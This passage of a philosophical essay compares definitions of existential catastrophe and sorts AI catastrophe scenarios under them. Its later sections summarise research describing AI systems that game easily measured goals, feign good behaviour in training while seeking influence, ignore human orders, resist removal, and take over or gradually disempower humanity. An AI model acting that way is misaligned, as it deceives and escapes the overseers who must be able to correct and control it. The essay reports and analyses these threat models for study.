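Greaves's survey includes an alternative definition, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value, whatever anyone expected. A world dictatorship that fell after ten years would not count. People living under it could not be sure whether it was an existential catastrophe, but they could still say that it probably was, and people beforehand would still have had good reason to prevent it.

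An even odder consequence of the approach is that an act of kindness could be an existential catastrophe, judged by its results. Suppose someone helps a pedestrian across the road. The delay slightly changes whom the pedestrian meets and when, and through a long chain of such changes a person is born who would not otherwise have existed. A century later, that person becomes the permanent dictator of the world.

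Greaves thinks it is odd but harmless to count helping someone at a crossing as an existential catastrophe because it unpredictably led to disaster. Refusing to help was just as likely to lead to disaster by some other route, so nobody should spend money on stopping people from helping at crossings. One could avoid the odd result by requiring that the harm be part of the event itself. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, for example, was a catastrophe partly because people count the deaths it caused as part of the tsunami. But this rule would exclude the standard cases, because nearly all the value that an existential catastrophe destroys lies in the ages that would have followed it.

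Defining existential catastrophe by expected value avoids the road problem, because helping a stranger across the road does not change the odds of a dictatorship in any way that someone could estimate. But it raises another problem, which Greaves illustrates with a dictatorship that uses powerful AI to make itself impossible to overthrow. Only the inner circle knows this, while everyone else organizes a resistance and reasonably hopes to win.

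Suppose the public puts the chance of success at 40 percent. With the earlier values, people would estimate the expected value of their future at 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 2 = 41.2. Then someone leaks proof that the regime is permanent, and the estimate falls to 2. If an existential catastrophe is whatever lowers expected value when people learn of it, the leak was one, even though it only revealed damage that the takeover had already done.

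Greaves therefore separates what an event causes from what it is evidence of. *Conditioning* on the leak means estimating what the world is probably like, given that the leak occurred. *Counterfactual imaging* means estimating what would follow if the leak occurred, while keeping previous estimates of everything the leak does not cause. In her example, leaking a document cannot make a regime harder to overthrow, so the 40 percent estimate stays the same and the leak does not count as an existential catastrophe. The takeover does count, because it causes the bad future.

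One could also use chances that exist whether or not anyone knows them, such as a coin's even chance of landing heads. Greaves mentions President Kennedy's estimate of the chance of nuclear war, which many people would take as a claim about the situation and not only about his state of mind. The chance of recovery would then drop at the takeover but not at the leak. However, it is hard to say which theory should supply the chances, since physics, psychology and political science describe the same events at different levels. Greaves leans towards probabilities based on the available evidence. But once everybody knows that a catastrophe has happened, it is already part of the evidence and can no longer lower anyone's estimate, so she suggests judging it by the evidence from before it happened.

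These refinements would seldom change what anyone should do. People facing a real threat of tyranny do not need to choose between conditioning and imaging before they act. Greaves says that the conclusions she finds odd would not lead people to spend resources badly. In practice, the refinements help people who disagree about whether something was an existential catastrophe find out whether they disagree about the facts or only about the definition.

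### Is potential just expected value?

Greaves tries three ways of making "potential" precise. The first identifies it with the best future that is still possible. On this definition, the takeover in the earlier example does no harm to potential, since a free future worth 100 is still possible afterwards. She reaches the same result with a case that has a 1 percent chance of escape. Strictly speaking, hardly any future ever becomes impossible, since even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle put every human atom back in place.

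On a second reading, potential is the expected value if humanity acts as well as it can. Many of the disasters that worry researchers happen because people act badly, so assuming the best possible conduct excludes the permanent dictatorship. On the third reading, potential is expected value, with each possible future weighted by its probability. Greaves concludes that the word "potential" adds nothing, and she would leave it out of the official definition.

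That step may lose the common distinction between lacking an ability and failing to use it, as when a gifted student is free to study but never does. Convergence Analysis makes the same distinction, treating a humanity that keeps its potential but never uses it well as a separate problem from an existential catastrophe. If everyone expects humanity to remain free but waste every century, expected value is low from the beginning, so no event lowers it and no catastrophe occurs, though the future may be as poor as one under the regime. The language of potential lets people describe what such a humanity still has.

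Greaves also restores the requirement, dropped by Cotton-Barratt and Ord, that the loss be permanent. She imagines a sadist who, during this century, creates and tortures more people than anyone expects to live after 2200. The sadist then dies and the world returns to normal. The loss of expected value could match that of extinction, but she regards the case as unrealistic and prefers to exclude it by requiring permanence. A later escape from a regime does not cancel its permanence in her sense, because permanence is judged on the evidence available when the regime took over. She would call the takeover an existential catastrophe and the escape a eucatastrophe. Someone who thinks that preventing suffering matters most may still want to count the sadist's act as an existential catastrophe, however brief it was.

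Her preferred definition measures the lost fraction against a scenario in which humanity dies out at once and without pain. This works as long as extinction would be an enormous loss. Suppose instead that life under the regime is worth −10, so that it is worse than nothing. With a 5 percent chance of escape, expected value after the takeover is

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × (−10) = −4.5.

The takeover still counts as an existential catastrophe, as it should, because it has destroyed more value than extinction would have. But from then on extinction would be an improvement, and "a large fraction" of a negative quantity makes no sense. Under Greaves's formula, even an event that changed nothing would then be an existential catastrophe. She acknowledges that such definitions assume extinction to be very bad, and says that people who disagree would need a different measure.

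None of these proposals has replaced the older wording. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of the field, *Extinction of the human species* (2025), still defines existential risk in the words Bostrom used in 2013.

### Would machine successors count as survivors?

Under Bostrom's definitions, a sufficiently capable machine that killed everyone could count as a survivor. Greaves adds the condition of sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. Her best version of the extinction definition requires the premature end of life from Earth that is both intelligent and sentient. She chose these two properties because they make humans unusually important among Earth's species. People have a great capacity for well-being, and only they have the technology to spread it widely. If another species or an AI with both properties took over, she writes, this need not be a catastrophe from an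 impartial point of view.

In a footnote, she goes further and suggests that what ultimately matters is that large numbers of beings live well throughout the long future. An AI without any feelings could bring that about. If it replaced humanity and went on to create a great many happy beings of some other kind, the outcome would not have to be an existential catastrophe. Her test for successors is therefore whether the machines are sentient or, failing that, whether the beings they create live well.

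Ord instead looks for moral agency. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes in a second post, he explains that he speaks of humanity because humans are the only known beings who respond to moral reasons and can decide to do what is best. If people give rise to new kinds of moral agents, he would include them. The two tests usually give the same result, but not always. A civilization of blissful machines that could not tell right from wrong would meet Greaves's test more easily than Ord's. Unfeeling machines that scrupulously followed moral arguments might qualify as moral agents in Ord's sense, although he listed replacement by machines incapable of feeling among his dystopias.

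Torres thinks that defining the survivors either narrowly or broadly gives the wrong result. If an existential catastrophe means the end of *Homo sapiens*, then evolving over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species would count as one. Torres calls this the problem of good extinction. If it means the end of intelligent life, then the religious extremist's copies in Torres's earlier example would not have caused one. Torres calls this the problem of bad extinction. Torres tentatively defines the victims as the present population or any future population that we care about.

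The table compares how the definitions would treat machines that have killed everyone.

| The machines afterwards | Bostrom (2013) | Greaves | Torres's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel, and live well for ages | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Feel nothing, and make nothing of value | Flawed realization | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Feel nothing, but create many happy beings | No catastrophe if the future is good enough | Not necessarily a catastrophe | Catastrophe |

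Torres's verdict in the first and third rows matches what most people would say about the murder of eight billion human beings, but it depends on who "we" are. Someone who cared more about the machines than about their victims could reach the opposite verdict using the same definition. Greaves, like Bostrom, would have to condemn the killing on other grounds.

An observer might also be unable to tell whether the machines feel anything, as in Bostrom's example of a rich world with nobody in it. Under Greaves's test, perhaps no one present could then classify the event.

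### Why would extinction be bad at all?

Torres's deeper objection, made in 2015, is that no fact about the world settles what "potential" means. This applies to every definition based on a lost future. An anarcho-primitivist might say that humanity would fulfil its potential by returning to hunting and gathering, and others would measure progress by happiness, as Bhutan does, rather than output.

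Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short. On what Torres calls *further-loss views*, being extinct is also bad, because of everything that would then never happen. On *equivalence views*, which Torres holds, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. So if everyone freely chose to have no children and the last people died peacefully of old age, nothing bad would have happened. A third group, the pro-extinctionists, think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most still object to killing.

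The disagreement shows in the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was much larger than the difference between the first and second, because the last 1 percent could have rebuilt and gone on for ages. On an equivalence view, the last 1 percent are people like the others, so their deaths make the toll about one ninety-ninth worse.

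Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and Greaves in her preferred definition, all agree with Parfit. For someone with an equivalence view, extinction is just the largest possible death toll, and it raises no moral problem that a very large massacre does not. Such a person could still want a word for permanent tyranny, since its victims exist and suffer. Greaves thinks that people who do not regard extinction as an enormous loss are still likely to find a use for a broader concept that covers cases like a worldwide dictatorship.

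### One line across a continuous scale

If existential catastrophe is defined by the loss of expected value, the threshold looks arbitrary. With a threshold of 50 percent, an event that destroys 51 percent of the future's expected value is an existential catastrophe and one that destroys 49 percent is not, though the two losses are almost equally bad. Bostrom's Maxipok rule has the same weakness, since it distinguishes futures only by which side of the threshold they fall on.

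Nick Beckstead made this objection early, in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). He accepted that humanity's long-term potential matters enormously, but argued that many actions can affect it and that Bostrom had given no special reason to think reducing existential risk was the best of them.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi add a case in which following maxipok would be a mistake. Small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1 percent. A strong world government would remove this risk completely, so following maxipok would mean creating one. But the government would also be authoritarian and would reduce cultural diversity, making the future 5 percent less valuable for as long as it lasts.

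To see what goes wrong, let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people avoid one. The subscript 0 marks the figures without the new policy and 1 the figures with it. The gain in expected value is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first part comes from making catastrophe less likely and the second from making the surviving future better or worse. If a future without the government is worth 100, the sum is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (−5), or −4. People who follow Maxipok consider only the first part. With these figures, the world government would be worth having only if it reduced the risk by more than 5 percentage points.

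MacAskill (2025) thinks the second part has been greatly neglected. His *Better Futures* distinguishes surviving (the chance of avoiding a near-total loss this century) from flourishing (how good the future will be if people avoid that loss). He puts the chance of surviving above 80 percent, but expects a future in which people survive to achieve less than 10 percent of the value of the best feasible one. The table, based on his figures, shows the gain from solving each problem completely, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

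| Chance of surviving | Value of the future if humanity survives | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from making the future as good as possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

In the first row, raising the value of a surviving future from 10 percent to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. The ratios depend almost entirely on the low figure for flourishing, which is as much an ethical judgement as a forecast. Survival is the larger problem for someone who keeps the 80 percent chance of survival but thinks that a peaceful, happy and free world would already achieve 90 percent of what is possible. On those figures, guaranteeing survival would add 18 percentage points of expected value, and perfecting the future would add 8.

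### Do futures fall into two groups?

In a reply to Beckstead, Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is less useful if many equally plausible futures lie between the very good and the very bad. But he suspected that many sufficiently good civilizations would move towards the best path over time.

MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption of a sharp split "Dichotomy", and they examine three ways of supporting it. The first is Bostrom's suggestion that a civilization past some moral threshold might be drawn towards an ideal society, as a planet's gravity captures a passing object. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing arguments that could change their mind. Very rich people eventually run out of selfish uses for their money, but this doesn't help, because they might spend the rest on mistaken moral aims, such as endless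 temples to a favoured god.

A second defence is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a hundred billion people living freely and happily, with nature restored and science advancing. They admit that they would not give up this world for a 0.1 percent chance of a better one, however good, and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. If any decent future is already near the limit, survival is nearly all that matters. But suffering seems to have no such limit, since a hell ten times the size seems about ten times as bad. Even a tiny chance of a vast hell could then outweigh all the possible good, and someone who held this view might have to favour extinction, so this defence does not establish Maxipok either.

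The third defence starts from the opposite idea, that the best use of matter and energy might be thousands of times better than almost any other. Futures in which it was found would be superb, and the rest would be comparatively worthless. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this premise, noting that reports of ecstasy suggest huge differences between experiences, while research on the senses suggests that feelings intensify much more slowly than the stimuli that cause them. But they argue that even if the premise is true, different groups may control different parts of space. If those who pursue the best use control 30 percent of the stars, the future gets about 30 percent of the possible value, and any other share is possible too.

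This argument is weaker if space ends up divided among a very large number of groups. The outcome would then depend on the average of many independent choices, which tends to vary little and is hard for anyone today to shift. Getting humanity safely to the point of division might again be the main thing people could influence. MacAskill and Assadi's case works best with a few large blocs, where a change in one bloc's values noticeably changes the whole.

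They also consider whether anything short of an existential catastrophe could affect the very distant future, since the effects of most historical events fade away. They think early decisions about power and values could last because AI could enforce them and star systems could be easy to defend. They would replace the single aim of reducing existential risk with a focus on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Examples include deciding the legal rights of digital minds and the rules for claiming resources in space.

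### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Cotton-Barratt, who helped to put expected value into the definition, has defended Bostrom's rule against this criticism. In a comment collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he points out that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb cannot be false, and one wrong answer does not refute it. He says people should ask how often it gives good advice compared with other simple rules. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi made the rule stricter than Bostrom did and then attacked a correspondingly strict version of Dichotomy.

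He finds a weaker version much more plausible. In this version, most events that could lock in some feature of civilization, and so predictably move it away from the best futures, would leave it with less than 10 percent of the value it could otherwise have had. Those events would then be existential catastrophes, so preventing them would already fall under Maxipok. The 5 percent loss from the world government would be a rare exception. Nobody has evidence about how large such losses typically are, so both sides are relying on intuition, but the weaker version shows that Maxipok can hold without a perfectly sharp split.

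The rule also has a practical advantage. Rival governments can agree to avoid ending the world even if they disagree about what the future should be like, but improving a future that would be acceptable anyway means choosing whose idea of improvement to follow. MacAskill recognises this difficulty. He regards doubts about how much anyone can do to improve flourishing as the strongest argument against his view, and concludes only that such work is about as important as work on survival. He warns against committing to any one vision of the ideal future. In the near term he wants "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is low, many moral outlooks can thrive and society can still steer towards the best outcomes, whatever they prove to be. Bostrom gave a similar reason in 2013 for keeping humanity's options open.

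## Where would the AI catastrophe scenarios discussed today fall?

Bostrom's four terms describe what is left of the future after a disaster. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes how AI might go badly wrong without one malicious machine taking its makers by surprise. It also uses "bang" and "whimper", but for a sudden and a slow loss of human control, respectively.

### Two kinds of whimper

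Christiano's whimper scenario starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. Machine learning improves by trial and error, so it works best on goals that can be scored quickly. It is easier to train a system to win someone's vote than to help them work out how to vote, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. As companies and governments come to depend on such systems, the scores drift away from what people wanted. Police forces might keep complaints down by hiding their failures. Investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies while their advisers trick them into thinking that the money gives them influence.

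People would correct these faults for a while, until the system became too complex for humans to reason about. Christiano thought people might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer.

Christiano's bang scenario involves AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training could favour them, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They would behave well for as long as they needed people. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might strike when people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automated systems. Some systems would stop cooperating, the disruption would make others fail, and the influence-seekers would hold on to power afterwards. Christiano expected a lot of destruction but did not say that everyone would die. He added that much the same could happen quietly, if generals one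 day gave an order and the machines ignored it.

Suppose that over thirty years people hand government, business and policing to AI systems that aim for high scores on satisfaction surveys. Nobody yet lives much longer or is much more intelligent than people today. The systems keep everyone fed and entertained, block any research or reform that might lower the scores, and cannot be removed. This is a whimper in Christiano's sense but not in Bostrom's, which requires a posthuman civilization to arise and then decay. In Bostrom's classification it is a crunch if the systems are too limited to count as a form of posthumanity, and a shriek if they do count. Christiano's bang also differs from Bostrom's, since a breakdown that left a billion people alive under machine rule would not be an extinction, which Bostrom's requires.

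Christiano's whimper scenario extends to the settlement of space, by which time present human values would be one weak force among many. In Bostrom's 2002 classification, this might be a whimper, a shriek or even an acceptable future, depending on how the stronger forces shaped that settlement.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he explained why people might be unable to undo the handover. He imagined 100 billion AI "employees" doing most of the world's work. By then people would have no other workforce, the system could easily stop anyone who tried to dismantle it, and almost everyone active in the world, including the machines, would want it to continue. The permanence of the handover matters to the classification because none of Bostrom's categories applies to a loss of control that people can reverse.

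### Sudden and cumulative causes

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also distinguishes fast from slow catastrophes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Kasirzadeh calls a risk *decisive* if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources. A risk is *accumulative* if smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

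Her example of an accumulative risk is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos and targeted propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, hospitals and communications fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The blackout might have been a temporary emergency if these earlier problems had not already weakened society.

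Neither of these two kinds of cause determines the outcome. A decisive takeover could kill everyone or leave them alive under a machine's control. The collapse of 2040 would be a crunch if the survivors never rebuilt, but a bang if the wars killed everybody, however slowly the trouble had built up.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is a reason to expect a collapse to spread, but the world economy recovered from the pandemic, so it is not a reason to expect a collapse to last. Her scenario does not explain why the survivors would fail to rebuild, which Bostrom asked anyone predicting a permanent collapse to do.

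She contrasts her view with Toby Ord's, who wrote that an existential catastrophe is "a single decisive event" and not a series of events that are bad in total. But Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, so the world of 2040 could have passed its decisive moment years before the blackout without anyone noticing.

The distinction between decisive and accumulative risks is more useful for prevention. Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risks, modeled on the rules against spreading nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies to watch different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses that could bring down the whole banking system.

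### Gradual disempowerment

A slow loss of control need not end in a crash. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to function. About 60 percent of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. This dependence may matter more than voting and shopping, the controls that people notice.

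If AI systems replace people as workers, officials and soldiers, both kinds of control weaken. Competition among firms and among governments is enough to cause this, even if no AI system plots against people. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens because they do not need their taxes.

Repairing one system can weaken another. A government could tax the profits of AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would keep people fed. But citizens would then rely for their income on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

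Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of the problem. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer, but they lose nearly all their influence and the economy turns to projects that are of no use to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences than ever but are marginal within modern states. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, and markets might stop supplying necessities that few people could pay for. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction. They consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of potential, because people could no longer direct resources towards their own goals.

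*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both this scenario and Kasirzadeh's under "gradual loss of control", because neither has a single culprit or defining event. That grouping makes sense for a regulator looking for causes, but it puts a world that collapses in the same class as one whose economy may never stop growing.

The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks that both accounts neglect the resistance people would surely put up. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he complains that they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. He recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI might provoke mass movements and open conflict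 before anyone had built it. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and think that automated police could stop protests before they began. But they do not show that resistance would fail in every country and forever, as it would have to for the loss of influence to be permanent. Jedlička therefore has a serious objection to calling gradual disempowerment an existential catastrophe. However, resistance could also lead to a conflict over AI that turns a slow decline into a devastating war.

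### Three endpoints

A paper from October 2026 classifies outcomes directly. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three:

- **Human extinction** means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive.
- **Irreversible civilizational collapse** means that people have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization, though some may survive.
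- **Permanent human disempowerment** means that people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and any realistic way of getting it back. They may still be numerous and prosperous.

Extinction, collapse and disempowerment can overlap, so adding their probabilities can overstate the chance of at least one. If a forecaster gives extinction 6 percent, collapse 3 percent and disempowerment 8 percent, that chance could be anywhere from 8 to 17 percent. It would be 8 percent if every extinction or collapse also involved disempowerment, meaning a permanent loss of influence.

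Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a small chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible. Anyone who calls a collapse permanent has to explain why the means of recovery would stay out of reach, and a long disruption is not enough evidence. They also distinguish human extinction from the end of humanity's prospects, and treat extinction as existential on the assumption that no successors would carry those prospects on.

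The biggest difference from Bostrom's schemes is that Sienicki and Sienicki's does not require humanity to develop beyond what it is now. A contented society that could never advance beyond today's technology is a crunch in Bostrom's 2002 scheme, but it would avoid all three of their endpoints as long as it governed itself. Rule by a superintelligence that was wise and let everyone flourish would be an acceptable future for Bostrom, but Sienicki and Sienicki would still call it permanent disempowerment if people could never take back control.

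### Extinction in statements and surveys

Public discussion has narrowed the subject further. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In a survey later that year, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Neither the statement nor the survey question mentions a civilization that stops developing or one that squanders the resources of space.

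Focusing on extinction lets people who disagree about posthumanity, such as a bishop, a trade unionist and a transhumanist, sign the same statement. Cremer and Kemp proposed roughly this separation of extinction from questions of value.

The 2023 statement mentions only extinction, which leaves out a permanent tyranny with eight billion living subjects, so a reader may take survival to be enough. The survey's wording includes such a tyranny but combines it with extinction, so an answer of 10 percent does not show how much of that probability the respondent assigned to everyone dying. Respondents may also have disagreed about whether a comfortable life without influence counts as "severe".

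Officials have a similar difficulty with the phrase "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions and found that even the two most widely backed ones differ. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, people who lose control have no clear path to regaining it, while the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply this.

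Stix and colleagues propose a scale with three steps. A *deviation* is easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, and their example is human extinction. They left out disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature", so a machine government that kept people alive but could never be removed has no obvious place on the scale. It is too permanent to be bounded, and it falls short of the extinction that defines strict loss of control.

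### Six scenarios under four schemes

The table sorts six scenarios, assuming each lasts. The last column applies Cotton-Barratt and Ord's test of whether a scenario causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

| Scenario | 2002 category | 2013 class | Ord's tree | Expected-value test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone | Bang in Bostrom's list; shriek or no category if the AI survives | Flawed realization if the AI is technologically mature, otherwise human extinction | Extinction | Catastrophe, unless the AI's own future is valuable |
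| An AI rules over surviving humans | Shriek, or crunch if the AI is very limited | Flawed realization or permanent stagnation | Undesired or enforced dystopia | Catastrophe, unless the AI rules well |
| Gradual disempowerment | Crunch, shriek or whimper | Flawed realization, permanent stagnation or human extinction | Undesired dystopia or extinction | Catastrophe if the whole process counts as one event |
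| A few people rule through AI | Shriek, or crunch if they halt progress | Flawed realization or permanent stagnation | Enforced dystopia | Depends on what the rulers want |
| A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Desired dystopia, or no catastrophe | Depends on the danger avoided and the value of a world without superintelligence |
| A flourishing machine civilization without consciousness | Shriek, or whimper if conscious posthumans came first | Flawed realization | Desired dystopia or extinction | Catastrophe if only experience has value |

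**An AI kills everyone.** In the first three columns of results, the dispute is over whether the AI counts as a survivor. Bostrom's definitions allow it to. Ord refers to humanity, so the answer is simpler. Most recent writers avoid the problem by counting only human beings. Kasirzadeh does so deliberately, partly because AI companies promise to benefit "humanity". She takes Bostrom's wording to cover all sentient beings, but it refers to intelligence, not feeling, so even an unfeeling machine can count as a survivor. Under the expected-value test, the killing alone does not determine how the scenario is classified.

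**An AI rules over surviving humans.** In the 2002 scheme, this would be a shriek if the AI were a general superintelligence that held people back, and a crunch only if it were a very limited machine. The 2013 classes depend instead on how far technology develops. The outcome is a flawed realization if the AI develops all feasible technology but uses it badly, and permanent stagnation if it freezes technology at a low level.

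Ord's tree sorts dystopias by who wants them. A dystopia ruled by a machine is undesired if nobody wants that rule, but enforced if the machine counts as an inhabitant with wishes of its own. It could become a desired dystopia if the machine persuaded most people to like it. A machine that ruled well would fall into none of the four columns, though it could still be accused of disempowering people.

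**Gradual disempowerment.** The 2002 category depends on whether people lose their influence before or after anyone becomes posthuman. Kulveit and colleagues begin with economies like today's, and if people lose their influence before then, the result is a crunch or a shriek. But AI might first give people much longer lives and better minds. If that society flourished and then slowly lost what made it good, the result would be a whimper in Bostrom's sense as well as Christiano's. An economy run by capable machines would probably reach technological maturity, so flawed realization is the most likely of the 2013 classes. If everyone starved, both schemes would count that as the end of humanity, and Ord would classify it as extinction.

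The expected-value test has trouble with anything gradual, because it looks for an event. Say that each year of handing over control destroys 5 percent of the expected value that remains. After 45 years,

0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.10,

so 90 percent has gone, yet no single year comes near a threshold of 50 percent. The sensible answer is to treat the whole process as one event. But someone then has to decide when it began, and if people could see from the start where it would lead, much of the expected value was lost before the first job disappeared.

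**A few people rule through AI.** The category depends on what the rulers want, as it did in Bostrom's third shriek. The expected-value test can be lenient. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and one under selfish rulers is worth 2. If there is an even chance that the plotters will share power, the expected value after they seize the world is 51. That is a loss of 49 percent, so the seizure is not an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50 percent, and it falls even further short of the 90 percent that Greaves suggests. The test does not account for the objection that no one should gamble with the world in this way.

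### A ban on superintelligence

The ban is the hardest case to place, because many people who want one see it as a way to prevent an existential catastrophe. Under the 2002 scheme, a ban is a crunch if it permanently keeps people from becoming posthuman. A ban on all minds far beyond human level, including uploads and enhanced people, would almost certainly do that. A ban on machines alone might still let medicine greatly extend lives and improve brains, in which case it need not be a crunch.

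The 2013 standard is stricter because Bostrom expected a technologically mature civilization to be able to build superintelligent minds, even if it chose not to. If a ban also stopped the research and lasted forever, civilization would never gain that ability, and the result would be permanent stagnation.

A pause is different, because Bostrom's definitions require a permanent loss. In 2002 he proposed that if a laboratory developed advanced nanotechnology before anyone could defend against its misuse, states should restrict its uses, with thorough monitoring, until reliable defences were in place. A ban on superintelligence that ended when researchers had learned to control it would follow the same pattern. But if it matters most that people alive today reach the better future, a long enough pause would be a shriek.

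Many supporters ask for this kind of conditional ban. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.

Other supporters would keep the ban for good, and they reject the standard that makes it a disaster. They can point out that people without superintelligence could still cure diseases, end poverty, make art and govern themselves. They think calling that world a crunch assumes that humanity's purpose is to become something else. The ban also fits poorly in Ord's tree. If most people wanted it, it would have to be a desired dystopia, but his dystopias have little or no value, and few people would describe a free and prosperous world that way. Even if giving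 up all technical progress would be a catastrophe, as Ord thought it could be, giving up one technology is a smaller step. How much smaller depends on how much of the future's value needs superintelligence.

Supporters of a permanent ban do not have to reject expected value. The next table gives illustrative figures, assuming that a good outcome with superintelligence is worth 100, a bad one is worth nothing, and somebody will build superintelligence if there is no ban.

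| Value of a world without superintelligence | 80% chance that superintelligence goes well | 50% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ban lowers expected value by 88% | Lowers it by 80% | Doubles it |
| 70 | Lowers it by 13% | Raises it by 40% | Raises it fourteenfold |

At a threshold of 50 percent, the ban is an existential catastrophe in only two of the six cases. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone should favour a permanent ban even if a world without superintelligence achieves only a tenth of what is possible.

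Maxipok gives a different answer because it treats every existential disaster as equally bad. If the ban is certain to be a crunch, it has no chance of an okay outcome, so under this rule even a 5 percent chance that superintelligence goes well is better. This result is a good reason not to use the rule here.

The case against a ban does not depend on the yardstick either. Enforcing a permanent ban might require an authority that nobody could remove to closely monitor every large computer, and perhaps many people. That authority could also abuse its power in many other areas. Supporters might answer that states already inspect one another's nuclear plants without a world government. But improving hardware and algorithms could make secret violations easier, and nobody knows how intrusive the inspections would have to become.

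### Machines that feel nothing

In the last scenario the machines explore, invent and prosper, but have no experiences. In 2013 Bostrom used a future like this as an example of a flawed realization, so only people who reject his value judgement would dispute that cell. The 2002 category depends on how the world got there. If unfeeling machines replaced people directly, the result would be a shriek, provided the machines count as a form of posthumanity. If a society of conscious uploads gradually gave up its inner life to become more productive, the result would be a whimper.

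Ord classed a willing handover to unfeeling machines as a desired dystopia. But his classification sorts catastrophes by the condition humanity becomes stuck in, so if no humans remain, the outcome also fits his description of extinction.

Under the expected-value test, the size of the loss depends on whether anything besides experience matters. The loss is total for someone who cares only about happiness and suffering, but it may be smaller for someone who thinks knowledge or beauty is worth having even if no one enjoys it.

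Sienicki and Sienicki first ask whether any humans are alive. If none are, the outcome is extinction, whatever the machines achieve. If some are, and they still have a say in what happens, a large economy of unconscious machines might be no more of a catastrophe than a large number of factories.
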